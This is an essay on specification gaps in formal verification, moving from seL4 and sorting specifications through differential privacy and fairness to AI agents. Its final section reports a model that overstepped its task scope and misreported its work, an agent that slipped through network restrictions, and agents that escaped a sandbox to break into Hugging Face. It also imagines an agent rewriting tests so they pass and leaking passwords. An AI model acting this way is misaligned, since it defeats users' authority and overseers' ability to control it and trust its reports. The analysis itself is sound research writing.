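# Specification gaps in formal verification: finding the property that answers the practical question, and what AI can contribute

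## What a proof establishes, and four ways a specification can fall short

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a specification in every case the model covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that a proof covers every input, while a test suite checks only finitely many. Engineers have used formal verification mainly where bugs have serious consequences, such as in operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries.

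A proof establishes only what the specification states. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, warn that formal proofs show exactly what you stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want". A specification gap is any difference between what a specification guarantees and what people wanted. Many gaps are slips that an engineer can repair in an afternoon once somebody notices them. In the hardest case, people agree on the outcome they want, but nobody knows of a provable statement that would ensure it.

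### The parts of a verification

In seL4, the system is a kernel, the innermost layer of an operating system, running on a physical chip. Nothing can be proved directly about a chip, so the proof is about a model, which describes in logic what each statement of the kernel's C code does and, for some processors, what each machine instruction does. The specification describes how the kernel must behave. The proof is a long derivation showing that the model meets the specification. The proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic.

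A specification consists of properties. Each property is a statement about a system's behaviour that someone can write in logic and prove or refute. The seL4 project proves that its kernel's C code does what the specification describes "and nothing more". It separately proves that the kernel prevents an application from changing data without authorisation.

The model may be much further from the running system than it is here. As *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods* points out, engineers who use TLA+, a language for describing designs, verify a model of the code and still have to write the code themselves. Their proof doesn't guarantee that the code matches the model.

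Four tools are common in this field. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people or programs write proofs that a built-in checker accepts or rejects. Rocq, long known as Coq, is an older proof assistant that works similarly. Dafny is a programming language in which the specification stands next to the code and an automatic solver looks for the proof. Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can now write code, proofs and specifications. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave several language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specification.

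The proof checker confirms that the proof establishes the specification for the model. This result means what it claims only if the specification, the model of the machine, the assumptions and the proof checker are all right. Together, these are called the trusted base. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Its strictest procedure rebuilds an untrusted proof in isolation and compares it with a statement that the user wrote beforehand. Even then, the manual lists human error in that statement among the remaining risks.

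seL4's list of assumptions is unusually explicit. Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and claimed a proof of everything else. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on some architectures, so the proof no longer assumes the compiler is correct there. It still assumes that about 340 lines of ARM assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The project also assumes that its logic is consistent and its prover works, but advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions first.

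seL4's record supports that advice. The project reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009, and small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including boot code and hardware assumptions. This is the project's own count, and it covers only departures from the specification, so it would omit behavior that users disliked but the specification required. The project acknowledges on the same page that users may have expectations the proved properties don't capture.

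### A sorting routine that sorts nothing

*Djinnlang* (2026), a paper on a language for programming by specification, calls sorting the canonical example for any specification language. It is a good one because everybody knows what the answer should look like. Suppose a team wants a routine that puts a list of numbers in increasing order, and writes:

> For every list l, sort(l) is ordered.

The *Insertion Sort* chapter of Software Foundations, a textbook for learners of Rocq, defines "ordered" in three clauses. The empty list is ordered, and so is any list of one element. A longer list is ordered if its first element is no greater than its second and the rest of the list is also ordered.

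Suppose a routine ignores its input and always returns the empty list. This output is ordered under the first clause, so the proof takes one step and the proof checker correctly accepts it.

This slip is easy to make. *The Specification Spectrum*, an Imperial College London essay on under-specified software, includes a test that runs a sorting routine on random lists and compares each element of the result with the next. The routine that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty result has no neighbours to compare. The essay presents its two hand-written examples as the weaker method, but they would have caught this routine, since one of them expects [1,2,3] from [1,3,2].

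The repair is a second clause:

> For every list l, sort(l) is ordered and sort(l) is a rearrangement of l.

Sullivan writes this specification in Lean for students, and *Insertion Sort* and *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) use the same two conditions in Rocq. The routine that returns the empty list fails on [3,1] because its output is not a rearrangement of the input. For plain numbers, the two conditions determine the output completely, since every list has exactly one ordered rearrangement.

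This specification is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't limit running time. Software Foundations says that it will prove nothing about efficiency, and insertion sort takes time proportional to N² on a list of length N, where better methods need about N log N steps. A routine that tried every rearrangement until it found an ordered one would also satisfy the specification, and on some lists of thirty numbers it would run for longer than a human lifetime. The specification doesn't limit memory either, so the routine may make a thousand copies of the list along the way.

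A sorting specification can also leave the order of equal items open. This doesn't matter for numbers, because equal numbers are interchangeable. But if the routine sorts payments by date, two payments from the same day may come out in either order, and a bank that wants them in order of arrival has to specify that. In *Djinnlang*, to prove that the sort always gives the same answer, the implementer must show that the comparison is a total order, meaning that two different items never tie. The verifier flags any type for which that fails.

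A specification may even need to state that the routine should finish. Rocq requires every function to return a result on every input, so a sorting function written in Rocq is guaranteed to finish. Elsewhere, a specification can omit this requirement by mistake. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical form of a correctness claim: for any input that meets the precondition (the condition on permitted inputs) and on which the program terminates, the output meets the postcondition (the condition on results). A program that loops forever on every input therefore satisfies every claim of this form.

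### Sound and complete specifications

Let I be the set of behaviours people want and S the set the specification allows, where one behaviour is everything a routine does across all its inputs. The specification is sound if it allows every behaviour people want (I ⊆ S), and complete if it rules out every behaviour they do not want (S ⊆ I).

The one-clause sorting specification is sound, because every routine that sorts returns ordered lists. It isn't complete, because the routine that always returns an empty list is in S but not in I. Adding the second clause removes that routine from S, and for someone who cares only about the output, S and I now coincide. Someone who also needs the answer quickly has a smaller I. The routine that tries every rearrangement is outside this I but still in S, so the same two-clause specification is incomplete for them.

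It is also easier to notice that a specification demands too much than that it demands too little. Suppose the team had mistakenly required each element to be strictly smaller than the next. No rearrangement of [2,2] meets that requirement, so no routine satisfies the specification. The proof of a correct sorting routine would fail, and somebody will look for the reason. An incomplete specification makes the proof easier, and a team whose proof succeeds has little reason to look further.

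The literature does not use "sound" and "complete" consistently. Lahiri uses them as here, but Wang and colleagues swap them, calling a generated specification "sound" if it is at least as strong as a trusted reference and "complete" if it is at most as strong. One of their examples is a specification for a routine that should return a shortest list from a collection. It requires the result to have the minimum length but does not require it to come from the collection, so for the collection {[1,2], [3]} it allows the answer [9]. Wang and colleagues call this specification complete but unsound, whereas in the terms defined above it is sound but incomplete.

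The fault is common in specifications that language models write. Wang and colleagues examined 13,716 model-generated files for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Of the files the verifier accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks without a flag. These were a search for empty statements, a test on concrete inputs and outputs, and a comparison with the reference specification. The other 57.7% were not necessarily bad, because a flag may mean only that an attempted proof of equivalence failed. The references may be faulty too, since a review of 61 suspicious ones labelled 36 as candidate defects.

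Specifications written by people also have gaps. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations. Some of the weak specifications came from the original sources. When a specification allowed a trivial solution, the models sometimes gave it, which was a correct answer to the task as written.

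None of these checks compares S with I itself, because I isn't written down. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe a user's intent as a set of acceptable programs and note that we can't directly test whether a program belongs to it. They expect even a formal specification that matches the user's description well to allow more programs than the user wants, because the description leaves out some of the intent.

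### Four kinds of gap

Specification gaps fall into four kinds:

- An omitted case is an input or behaviour that the specification leaves unconstrained although people care about it. A request to "create a file at /some/path", an example from Councilman and colleagues, leaves open who owns the file and who may read it.
- A misformalization is a formal statement that does not say what its author meant, such as a one-way implication where the author needed "if and only if".
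- Unmodelled surroundings are parts of the real world that matter to the outcome and that the model leaves out. The seL4 proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing.
- A missing property is a clear outcome for which nobody knows a formal statement whose truth would secure it. "People will perceive these two lines as aligned" is one.

Lahiri recounts the example of the one-way implication, a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a routine returning the elements two lists have in common. The specification required everything in the result to appear in both lists and the result to have no duplicates. It did not require everything in both lists to appear in the result, so the empty list passes here as well. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an automated check found the fault. Published verified code may also contain misformalizations. Symbolic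 Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), one party's account of a public dispute, claims that the specification of a decompression function in the cryptographic library libcrux is itself wrong.

An error can fit more than one of these kinds. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses informal proofs of binary search that treated integers as unbounded, although many programming languages use machine integers that overflow. It classifies the error as a wrong property but notes that it could equally be called a broken assumption about the machine. The choice matters little because the repair is the same.

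The newsletter has a good example of the fourth kind, a tiny routine called leftpad that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width, n. Volunteers have proved many versions of it correct. They prove that the length of the output equals n or the length of the original text, whichever is greater. But a user wants the text to take up n places on the screen. A Hebrew letter with vowel marks may count as several characters but occupy one place, in which case the verified Lean version adds too little padding. Somebody could fix that with enough work, although the core Unicode standard runs to 1,243 pages. But five vertical bars and five capital Ms also have equal length, and in many fonts their widths are very different. Whether two lines look aligned depends on the font, the reader and perhaps the operating system.

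In the first three kinds, somebody can say what the right statement is once they have seen the fault. Show the author the file with the wrong owner and she adds a line about ownership. Show her that the empty list passes and she turns the arrow into a double arrow. If the trouble is timing, she can extend the model to include time and prove that every run takes equally long, which may be a great deal of work but is work with a known target. Show the author of leftpad the bars and the Ms, and he will agree at once that they are out of line and still have nothing to write down. In terms of the two sets, people recognise members of I when they see them, and nobody can state an S that lies inside I and still admits a system worth having. (An S that forbids everything lies inside I too, and is useless.)

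A "missing" property may only be missing so far. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods*, Wayne says that formalizing human concepts is a serious challenge, giving "this should distinguish parks from birds" as an example, but adds that experts find appropriate specifications all the time. He contrasts that example with CompCert, a verified C compiler, whose goal of never miscompiling is already close to something a logician can write. The history of timing leaks partly supports the view that missing properties can be found later. According to Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, Paul Kocher surprised device builders by discovering that running time and power use reveal secret keys. They had always wanted the keys kept secret, but the requirement that every run take the same time became obvious only afterwards. So a missing property can become an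 omitted case once someone thinks of it. The distinction still matters in practice because checking the existing specification more carefully may not give anyone the idea.

Another option is to change the question to an easier one. If we restrict leftpad to plain English letters in a fixed-width font, alignment reduces to counting characters, which is easy to state and prove. This is often sensible, as long as everyone remembers that the proof guarantees nothing for users with other scripts or fonts.

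### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long distinguished verification, which means checking whether the system meets the specification, from validation, which means checking whether it is the right specification. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes Barry Boehm's 1984 formula, in which verification answers "am I building the product right?" and validation answers "am I building the right product?" Lecture notes from BYU add that a team can carry out verification even while building the wrong product.

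Formal proof belongs to verification. Software Foundations tells its students that they cannot prove they have the right specification, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The chapter suggests building confidence by stating the specification in two different forms and proving them equivalent. Students do this for "ordered", defining it once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing every pair of positions. The exercise would expose a slip in either definition, but it would not rule out the empty-list routine, because both definitions accept an empty list and both lack the forgotten clause.

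Trying a specification on concrete cases works better against such faults. The seL4 developers test code they have already proved correct, partly to confirm that the kernel's interface is what they intended. Diminished Capacity describes a similar check for programming languages, in which people who have written a formal description of C compare its predictions with what many existing compilers do. Lahiri takes pairs of inputs and correct outputs, alters the outputs, and counts how many of the wrong ones the specification rejects. For example, replacing the output [1,3] with [] in a sorting test exposes the flaw in the one-clause specification, which accepts the empty list.

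These methods need someone who can say which outputs are correct, and Lahiri argues that only the user has the authority to do so. Users can often judge single cases. In one of his examples, a user is asked whether the shared elements of [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] are [2,2]. By answering no, the user establishes that duplicates should be removed, without writing any logic. Enough such answers can expose a bad specification. They help less with leftpad, where a user can reject many misaligned pairs of lines and still have no candidate statement to correct.

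## Theory: from a desired outcome to a provable property

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, argues that no algorithm can determine whether a specification matches what a user wants. An algorithm can at least attempt to check code against a specification because both are formal objects, but a user's intention is not. People express what they want in ordinary language, often incompletely, and an algorithm can compare only what somebody has written down.

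In an example from Lahiri's 2026 article, Ann and Ben each ask for a routine that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1,2,3,2,4], Ann expects [1,2,3,4], with one copy of each number, while Ben expects [1,3,4], with every repeated number gone. Both receive a specification that keeps one copy. Any algorithm that reads only the request and the specification gets the same input in both cases, so it returns the same verdict, which is wrong for either Ann or Ben.

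Ben could state in logic that every number occurring more than once must be removed. An algorithm could then compare his statement with the specification and might find that they differ. But his statement is a second specification, and somebody still has to check whether it matches what he means.

This impossibility differs from the one Alan Turing proved for the halting problem. Whether a program halts on a given input is a precise mathematical question, and no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. "Is this what Ben wants?" becomes a mathematical question only once someone has replaced Ben's wish with a formula. Good guesses are still possible. If most people who ask for duplicates to be removed want what Ann wants, a language model that assumes so will usually be right, though it can't prove that it is.

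### What tests can still show

Some useful checks on a specification don't require knowing what anyone intended. A solver can look for contradictions, such as a sorting specification that no output can satisfy when the input is [2,2]. It can also derive consequences of the specification, which people often find easier to judge than the specification itself.

Specifications can also be compared with examples. Lahiri tried his altered-output check on 153 Dafny specifications for small programming tasks. GPT-4 wrote many of them, and researchers had labelled them by hand as wrong, weak or strong. His tool could process 64. With a few exceptions, specifications labelled strong rejected more than 66% of the altered outputs and those labelled weak rejected fewer. One exception was the specification for shared elements, which was labelled strong but rejected 60%. Another specification labelled strong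 was for a routine that should return the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so it would accept 1,000 for [1,4].

In at least three cases, the error was in the example rather than the specification. Somebody copying the tests had entered 25 as the cube of 5. An example is also a small formal statement, and it can differ from what its author meant. But it is easier to get right than a general rule, which is why the method works as well as it does.

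### Smith on models and the world

These checks involve only formal statements and people's judgments of them, so they don't test whether the statements describe the world the system will run in. Computer scientists and philosophers argued about this in the 1980s, when verification could handle programs of a few hundred lines and the US Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on it.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up reflections from the rising moon. The people assessing the threat disbelieved the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith says a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. The designers had not thought of the moon, so a specification written in their terms would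 probably have left it out too, and the program could have satisfied that specification and still raised the alarm.

Smith distinguishes a program, the model it is based on, and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions relate to models, but no comparable theory of how models relate to the world, and Smith thinks systems commonly fail in that second relationship. A simulation doesn't help here, because it is based on a model too. People who forgot the moon when they wrote the specification will probably forget it again when they write the simulator.

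He also shows how a specification can go wrong within the model. Suppose a program must take a number C and return numbers A and B with A × B = C. Its author proves it correct, tries it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. She adds the requirement that neither number may be 1. The next version returns −1 and −14. Smith concludes that a so-called proof of correctness shows only that the program is compatible with the specification, which is another formal description. He would call this "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness".

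Smith's last example is a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its inside between 3 and 6 degrees. The contract doesn't forbid a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens. It also rules out good refrigerators, since none will stay in that range with a running toaster inside. In the terms of the previous section, the specification is both incomplete and unsound. Smith says that nobody can write down everything they want, and that contracts between people work because common sense fills in the rest.

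I think that conclusion is true of "everything you want" and less troubling for the narrower claims that engineers usually prove.

An engineer can prove that the thermostat program switches the compressor off below 3 degrees without a full account of what a refrigerator is.

### Fetzer and his critics

Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer made a stronger claim in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that the idea of "program verification" depends on an ambiguity, because "program" can mean either an algorithm or a running program. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical machine, whose behavior they learn from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

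Ten researchers replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), which called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They mainly objected that Fetzer had attacked a position nobody held, since verifiers did not promise an absolute guarantee about hardware and had often written about the limits of their proofs. Boyer and Moore's *Program Verification* gives this objection some support, as it modestly describes the field as the use of formal techniques "to debug software and software specifications".

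Fetzer answered that his target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had called programming an exact science in which pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it. The logician Jon Barwise repeated that quotation when he reviewed the dispute, and a reader, Richard Dudley of MIT, pointed out in Barwise's column that Hoare had written of the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment", a phrase the quotation left out. Barwise replied that the missing phrase doesn't settle the matter, because "environment" is ambiguous. If it means the physical surroundings, Fetzer's argument applies, but if it means a mathematical model of them, Hoare's claim can stand.

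Other critics addressed the substance of Fetzer's argument. Barwise (1989) reports in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter. If it did matter, they said, no mathematical model of anything would be useful, and physical science would be impossible. Dobson and Randell treated a proof as evidence that a program will run correctly, and accused Fetzer of mistaking the proof for an explanation of why the program must run correctly.

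Barwise agreed with Fetzer about the limits of verification but thought he was too pessimistic about them. All applied mathematics depends on a fit between model and world that nobody can prove, yet engineers still use it to build bridges. Barwise blamed much of the quarrel on what he called the Fallacy of Identification, which is treating a model as if it were the thing it models. To prevent this confusion, Hähnle's *Program and Code* later proposed using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a machine.

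The two sides ended up closer than their tone suggests. Fetzer insisted in a Usenet post that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter, later made nearly the same point Smith had made in 1985, writing in a column that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" (quoted by the blogger egdaylight).

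It remains true that a proof relates a specification to a model, and that the fit of both to the world is an empirical question. How much this matters depends on the case. Bevier, Smith and Young have a good point about logic gates, which engineers understand well and test in enormous numbers, but it does not help in the case of the moon.

### From what a program does to what happens

John McCarthy, one of the first to publish on proving programs correct, drafted a reply to Fetzer that is more useful for finding properties than the rest of the dispute. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of language, between commanding someone to do something and getting him to do it, and applies it to a program that controls landings at an airport.

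A specification can be limited to the program's inputs, outputs and data. For example, it might require the program to clear an aeroplane to land only after the previous one has landed and left the runway. Whether the program meets this requirement is a purely mathematical question. If the specification instead requires that the aeroplanes land safely, meeting it also depends on sensors detecting where the aeroplanes are, radios working, pilots obeying, aeroplanes functioning properly, and no other aircraft ignoring the system.

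Write S for the specification of the program, A for the assumptions about the world and O for the outcome. McCarthy's suggestion is to prove two things:

> The program satisfies S.
>
> If S and A are both true, then O is true.

The assumptions in A still need support from experience and measurement, but listing them lets people inspect them. For the 1960 warning system, the list would have had to include the assumption that only missiles and known objects return radar signals, and an astronomer who read it might have objected.

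Barwise warns that A can be very hard to write. He considers a user much harder to model than the solar system, because a good model of the user may have to include her beliefs about the program, her desires and whether she can handle a mouse.

We can also use McCarthy's scheme to locate the gap when a property is missing. For the airport, people can write O in logic, at least roughly, and think of an S that would help secure it. For leftpad, nobody can write O. In some cases, as happened in privacy, people can write O, but no useful system could satisfy it.

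### Privacy: a new property after an impossibility proof

Statistical agencies want to publish facts about populations without exposing the people in them. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should teach nobody anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. This goal sounds like what people want, and it is precise enough to analyze mathematically.

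In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful database can guarantee that access to it reveals nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. In her example, Terry Gross's exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average height of women of various nationalities. An adversary already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone tells him little, but he can work out her height once he gets the average from the database.

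The general proof uses the same idea. If a database is useful, its answers contain something that outsiders could not have predicted. Somebody who knows a secret about Terry Gross could encrypt it with that unpredictable information as the key and give the result to the adversary, who could then read the secret only with access to the database. So for every useful database, there is some side information that would make its answers violate Dalenius's goal.

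This can happen even if Terry Gross is not in the database, so leaving out her record would not have protected her. Dwork therefore proposed comparing what people learn from the database with and without one person's record in it, whereas Dalenius had compared what they learn with and without the database itself.

Let M be a program that takes a database and returns an answer, with some randomness in how it chooses. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

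> Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Here S is a set of answers, not a specification. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5%. D and D′ can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions. The formula limits the effect of one record whatever the adversary already knows, so it needs no term for his knowledge.

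A survey method from the 1960s, randomized response, satisfies this definition. A researcher asks people whether they have ever taken an illegal drug. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads, she answers truthfully. On tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. The chances of a "yes" are:

> If the truth is yes: 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.
>
> If the truth is no: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

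Someone who has taken drugs answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't does so with probability 1/4. For "no", the probabilities are reversed. Either answer is therefore at most three times as likely from one as from the other, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The survey can still measure how common drug use is. If a fraction p of people have taken drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so a researcher who gets 350 "yes" answers from 1,000 people can estimate that p is 20%. But she can't conclude much about any one of the 350. If she previously thought a person had a 20% chance of having taken drugs, a "yes" raises this only to about 43%.

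Differential privacy, which nobody could state in 1977, is a property of a program that people can prove. In 2012 Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a system for checking such proofs in Coq.

Differential privacy guarantees less than its name may suggest. The adversary in Dwork's example can still work out Terry Gross's height, since the average hardly depends on any one woman. People still have to choose ε by deciding how much risk is acceptable. Privacy losses also add up. If someone answers the same question ten times with fresh coins, the limit on the ratio rises from 3 to 3¹⁰, which is 59,049. The definition doesn't protect the original records from a thief who copies them. It also doesn't require useful answers, so accuracy has to be specified separately. A program that ignores the database and always returns 42 satisfies the definition with ε = 0, much as the routine that always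 returned an empty list satisfied the one-clause sorting specification.

Dwork showed that what Dalenius wanted was impossible. Instead of formalizing it, she offered a different property, which many people accepted.

### Secrecy of encrypted messages

Cryptographers had faced a similar problem in the early 1980s. They wanted an encrypted message, or ciphertext, to reveal nothing about the original. Claude Shannon had defined this precisely in the 1940s as the requirement that seeing the ciphertext should not change the probability of any message. He also proved that this requires a secret key at least as long as all the messages it protects combined, which is impractical for most purposes. Public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt with a published key, cannot meet the requirement, because an eavesdropper with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message until one matched the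 ciphertext.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali limited the eavesdropper's computing time. Their definition, semantic security, requires that anything she can efficiently work out about a message from its ciphertext, she could have worked out almost as well without the ciphertext. An equivalent definition uses a game in which the eavesdropper picks two messages, receives the encryption of one, and must guess which. The encryption is secure if no efficient eavesdropper does noticeably better than guessing at random.

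The definition ruled out some schemes that had looked reasonable, such as public-key schemes that always encrypt the same message in the same way. If an eavesdropper knows that the message is "yes" or "no", she can encrypt both words herself and see which result matches the ciphertext. Secure public-key encryption therefore has to use randomness, and Goldwasser and Micali built a scheme that did.

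Semantic security closely resembles Dalenius's goal, since both compare what someone learns with and without access to something, the ciphertext in one case and the database in the other. Semantic security is achievable and Dalenius's goal is not because encryption separates the intended reader, who has a key, from the eavesdropper, who doesn't. With a public database, the person who should learn something from it may also be the adversary.

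Semantic security doesn't hide a message's length or stop an attacker from altering the message. In Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme, for example, anyone can flip an encrypted bit without knowing what it is. Cryptographers wrote stronger definitions to cover such attacks, and security proofs for real protocols such as Signal use later definitions in this tradition.

### Fairness: several properties that conflict

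Fairness has many formal definitions, and two reasonable ones appeared in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold the score, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

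Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two definitions conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. Here is an invented example with 100 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders the score misses | 20% | 20% |
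| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

In both groups, 80% of flagged people reoffend, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. We could remove that difference by wrongly flagging 12 more people in group B, but then only 16 of its 32 flagged people (50%) would reoffend, compared with 80% in group A.

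Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who don't.

The proof is short. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, x the average score of its reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else. If the scores mean what they say, the group's average score equals p, so

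> p·x + (1 − p)·y = p.

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation must hold for two different values of p. It is linear in p, so that is possible only if y = 0 and x = 1, which means the score gives every reoffender 100% and everyone else 0%. The three conditions therefore can't all hold unless prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at equal rates.

Dwork's impossibility theorem ruled out one goal and suggested a replacement, which became the generally accepted definition. The fairness theorems leave several achievable properties, and people disagree about which matters most. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about wrongful flags, while a judge who reads the score wants a flag to mean the same for everyone. A verifier could check any of these properties but can't derive the choice from mathematics.

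### What the successful definitions had in common

The definitions of differential privacy and semantic security both specify an adversary and what he can see and do. They replace a vague promise to reveal "nothing" with the question of whether he can tell which of two databases was used or which of two messages was encrypted. A mathematician can prove results about this without listing every harm a leak might cause.

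In both cases, an impossibility result also ruled out the naive goal and suggested what to change. Shannon's theorem assumed an eavesdropper with unlimited time, so Goldwasser and Micali limited her time. In Dwork's example, Terry Gross's privacy could be breached even if she was not in the database, so Dwork measured the effect of being in it.

The definitions then had to survive attempts to break them. An earlier definition of privacy, k-anonymity, fared worse. As described in Latanya Sweeney's 2002 paper, it requires each person in a published table to have the same identifying details, such as age and postcode, as at least k − 1 others. In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues pointed out a simple attack. If all k people with the same details have cancer, anyone who knows that a neighbour is among them learns that he has cancer, even though the table satisfies k-anonymity.

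Attacks on differential privacy have more often found faults in how people used it than in the definition itself. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that common implementations leaked information through the last digits of their random noise. The proofs had assumed exact real numbers, but computers round them. The definition was fine, but the proofs relied on a wrong model of the machine, which is the sort of failure Smith had worried about.

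We can't infer how often such a search succeeds from two successes chosen with hindsight, but they suggest that it can take a long time. Dalenius stated his goal in 1977, and differential privacy appeared in 2006. In between, careful reviewers could find faults in the existing definitions, as Machanavajjhala and colleagues did with k-anonymity, but finding a fault did not by itself supply the definition people needed.

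## AI safety: clear outcomes without an agreed property

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to carry out a task. Users want an agent to stay within the scope they authorized, which roughly means doing the task and nothing they would have objected to. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it didn't do this reliably. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had done.

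Almost everyone would agree that an agent should stay in scope, but people also want it to finish the job. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle never exceeds its scope, but it is of little use. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at completing tasks where earlier ones stopped short, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, found it hard to balance finishing tasks with staying in scope.

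### What engineers can prove about the software around an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program so that its tests pass. The language model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into actions. Engineers can prove properties of this software, such as:

The agent writes files only in the project's directory, contacts only addresses on an approved list, and deletes no file without a recorded approval.

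Such properties hold whatever the model outputs, because the software blocks any request that would break them. Proving them therefore doesn't require understanding the model.

But the agent could obey all three and still do something that would anger the user. It could rewrite the tests so that they always pass, which changes only files in the project. It could upload a file of customer passwords to the site where the team publishes its code, since that site is on the list. If the user approved deleting the old files in a folder on Monday, the agent could treat that approval as still valid on Friday, when the folder holds different files.

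Tighter rules can block actions the user would gladly allow. For example, the right repair may need a library from an address that isn't on the list. The specification is then unsound as well as incomplete, because it forbids some things people want and allows some things they don't. Somebody could require approval for every action and prove that the software enforces this, but the user would then have to read several hundred requests and would probably start approving them unread.

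We could try to write the outcome down directly:

> For every action the agent takes, the user would approve of it if she understood it.

"Would approve" and "understood" have no definition that a verifier could use, even though the statement looks like logic. Defining these terms would require a model of the user, including what she meant by her request and what she took for granted when making it. As with the aligned lines in the leftpad example, people can judge individual cases without being able to state the rule.

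The provable limits are still useful. A week before OpenAI shelved the model, an agent in a different training run used a gap in the company's network restrictions to query a public chatbot. A proof that the network had no route to the outside would have ruled out such a gap, provided the proof's model of the network was accurate. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommended training frontier models without live internet access and described several layers of isolation. It also acknowledged that sandboxing (confining a program to a restricted environment) had not been enough in July, when the company's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

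A deployed agent can't be confined so tightly, because it needs access to the user's files and accounts to be useful. With that access, its technical permissions may allow actions that it isn't authorized to take.

### Robust classifiers

Another approach is to prove something about the neural network itself. The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness, which concerns classifiers, networks that assign a label to an input such as a photograph. They became interested in it after Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. A classifier f is locally robust at a picture x if

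> for every x′ within distance ε of x, f(x′) = f(x).

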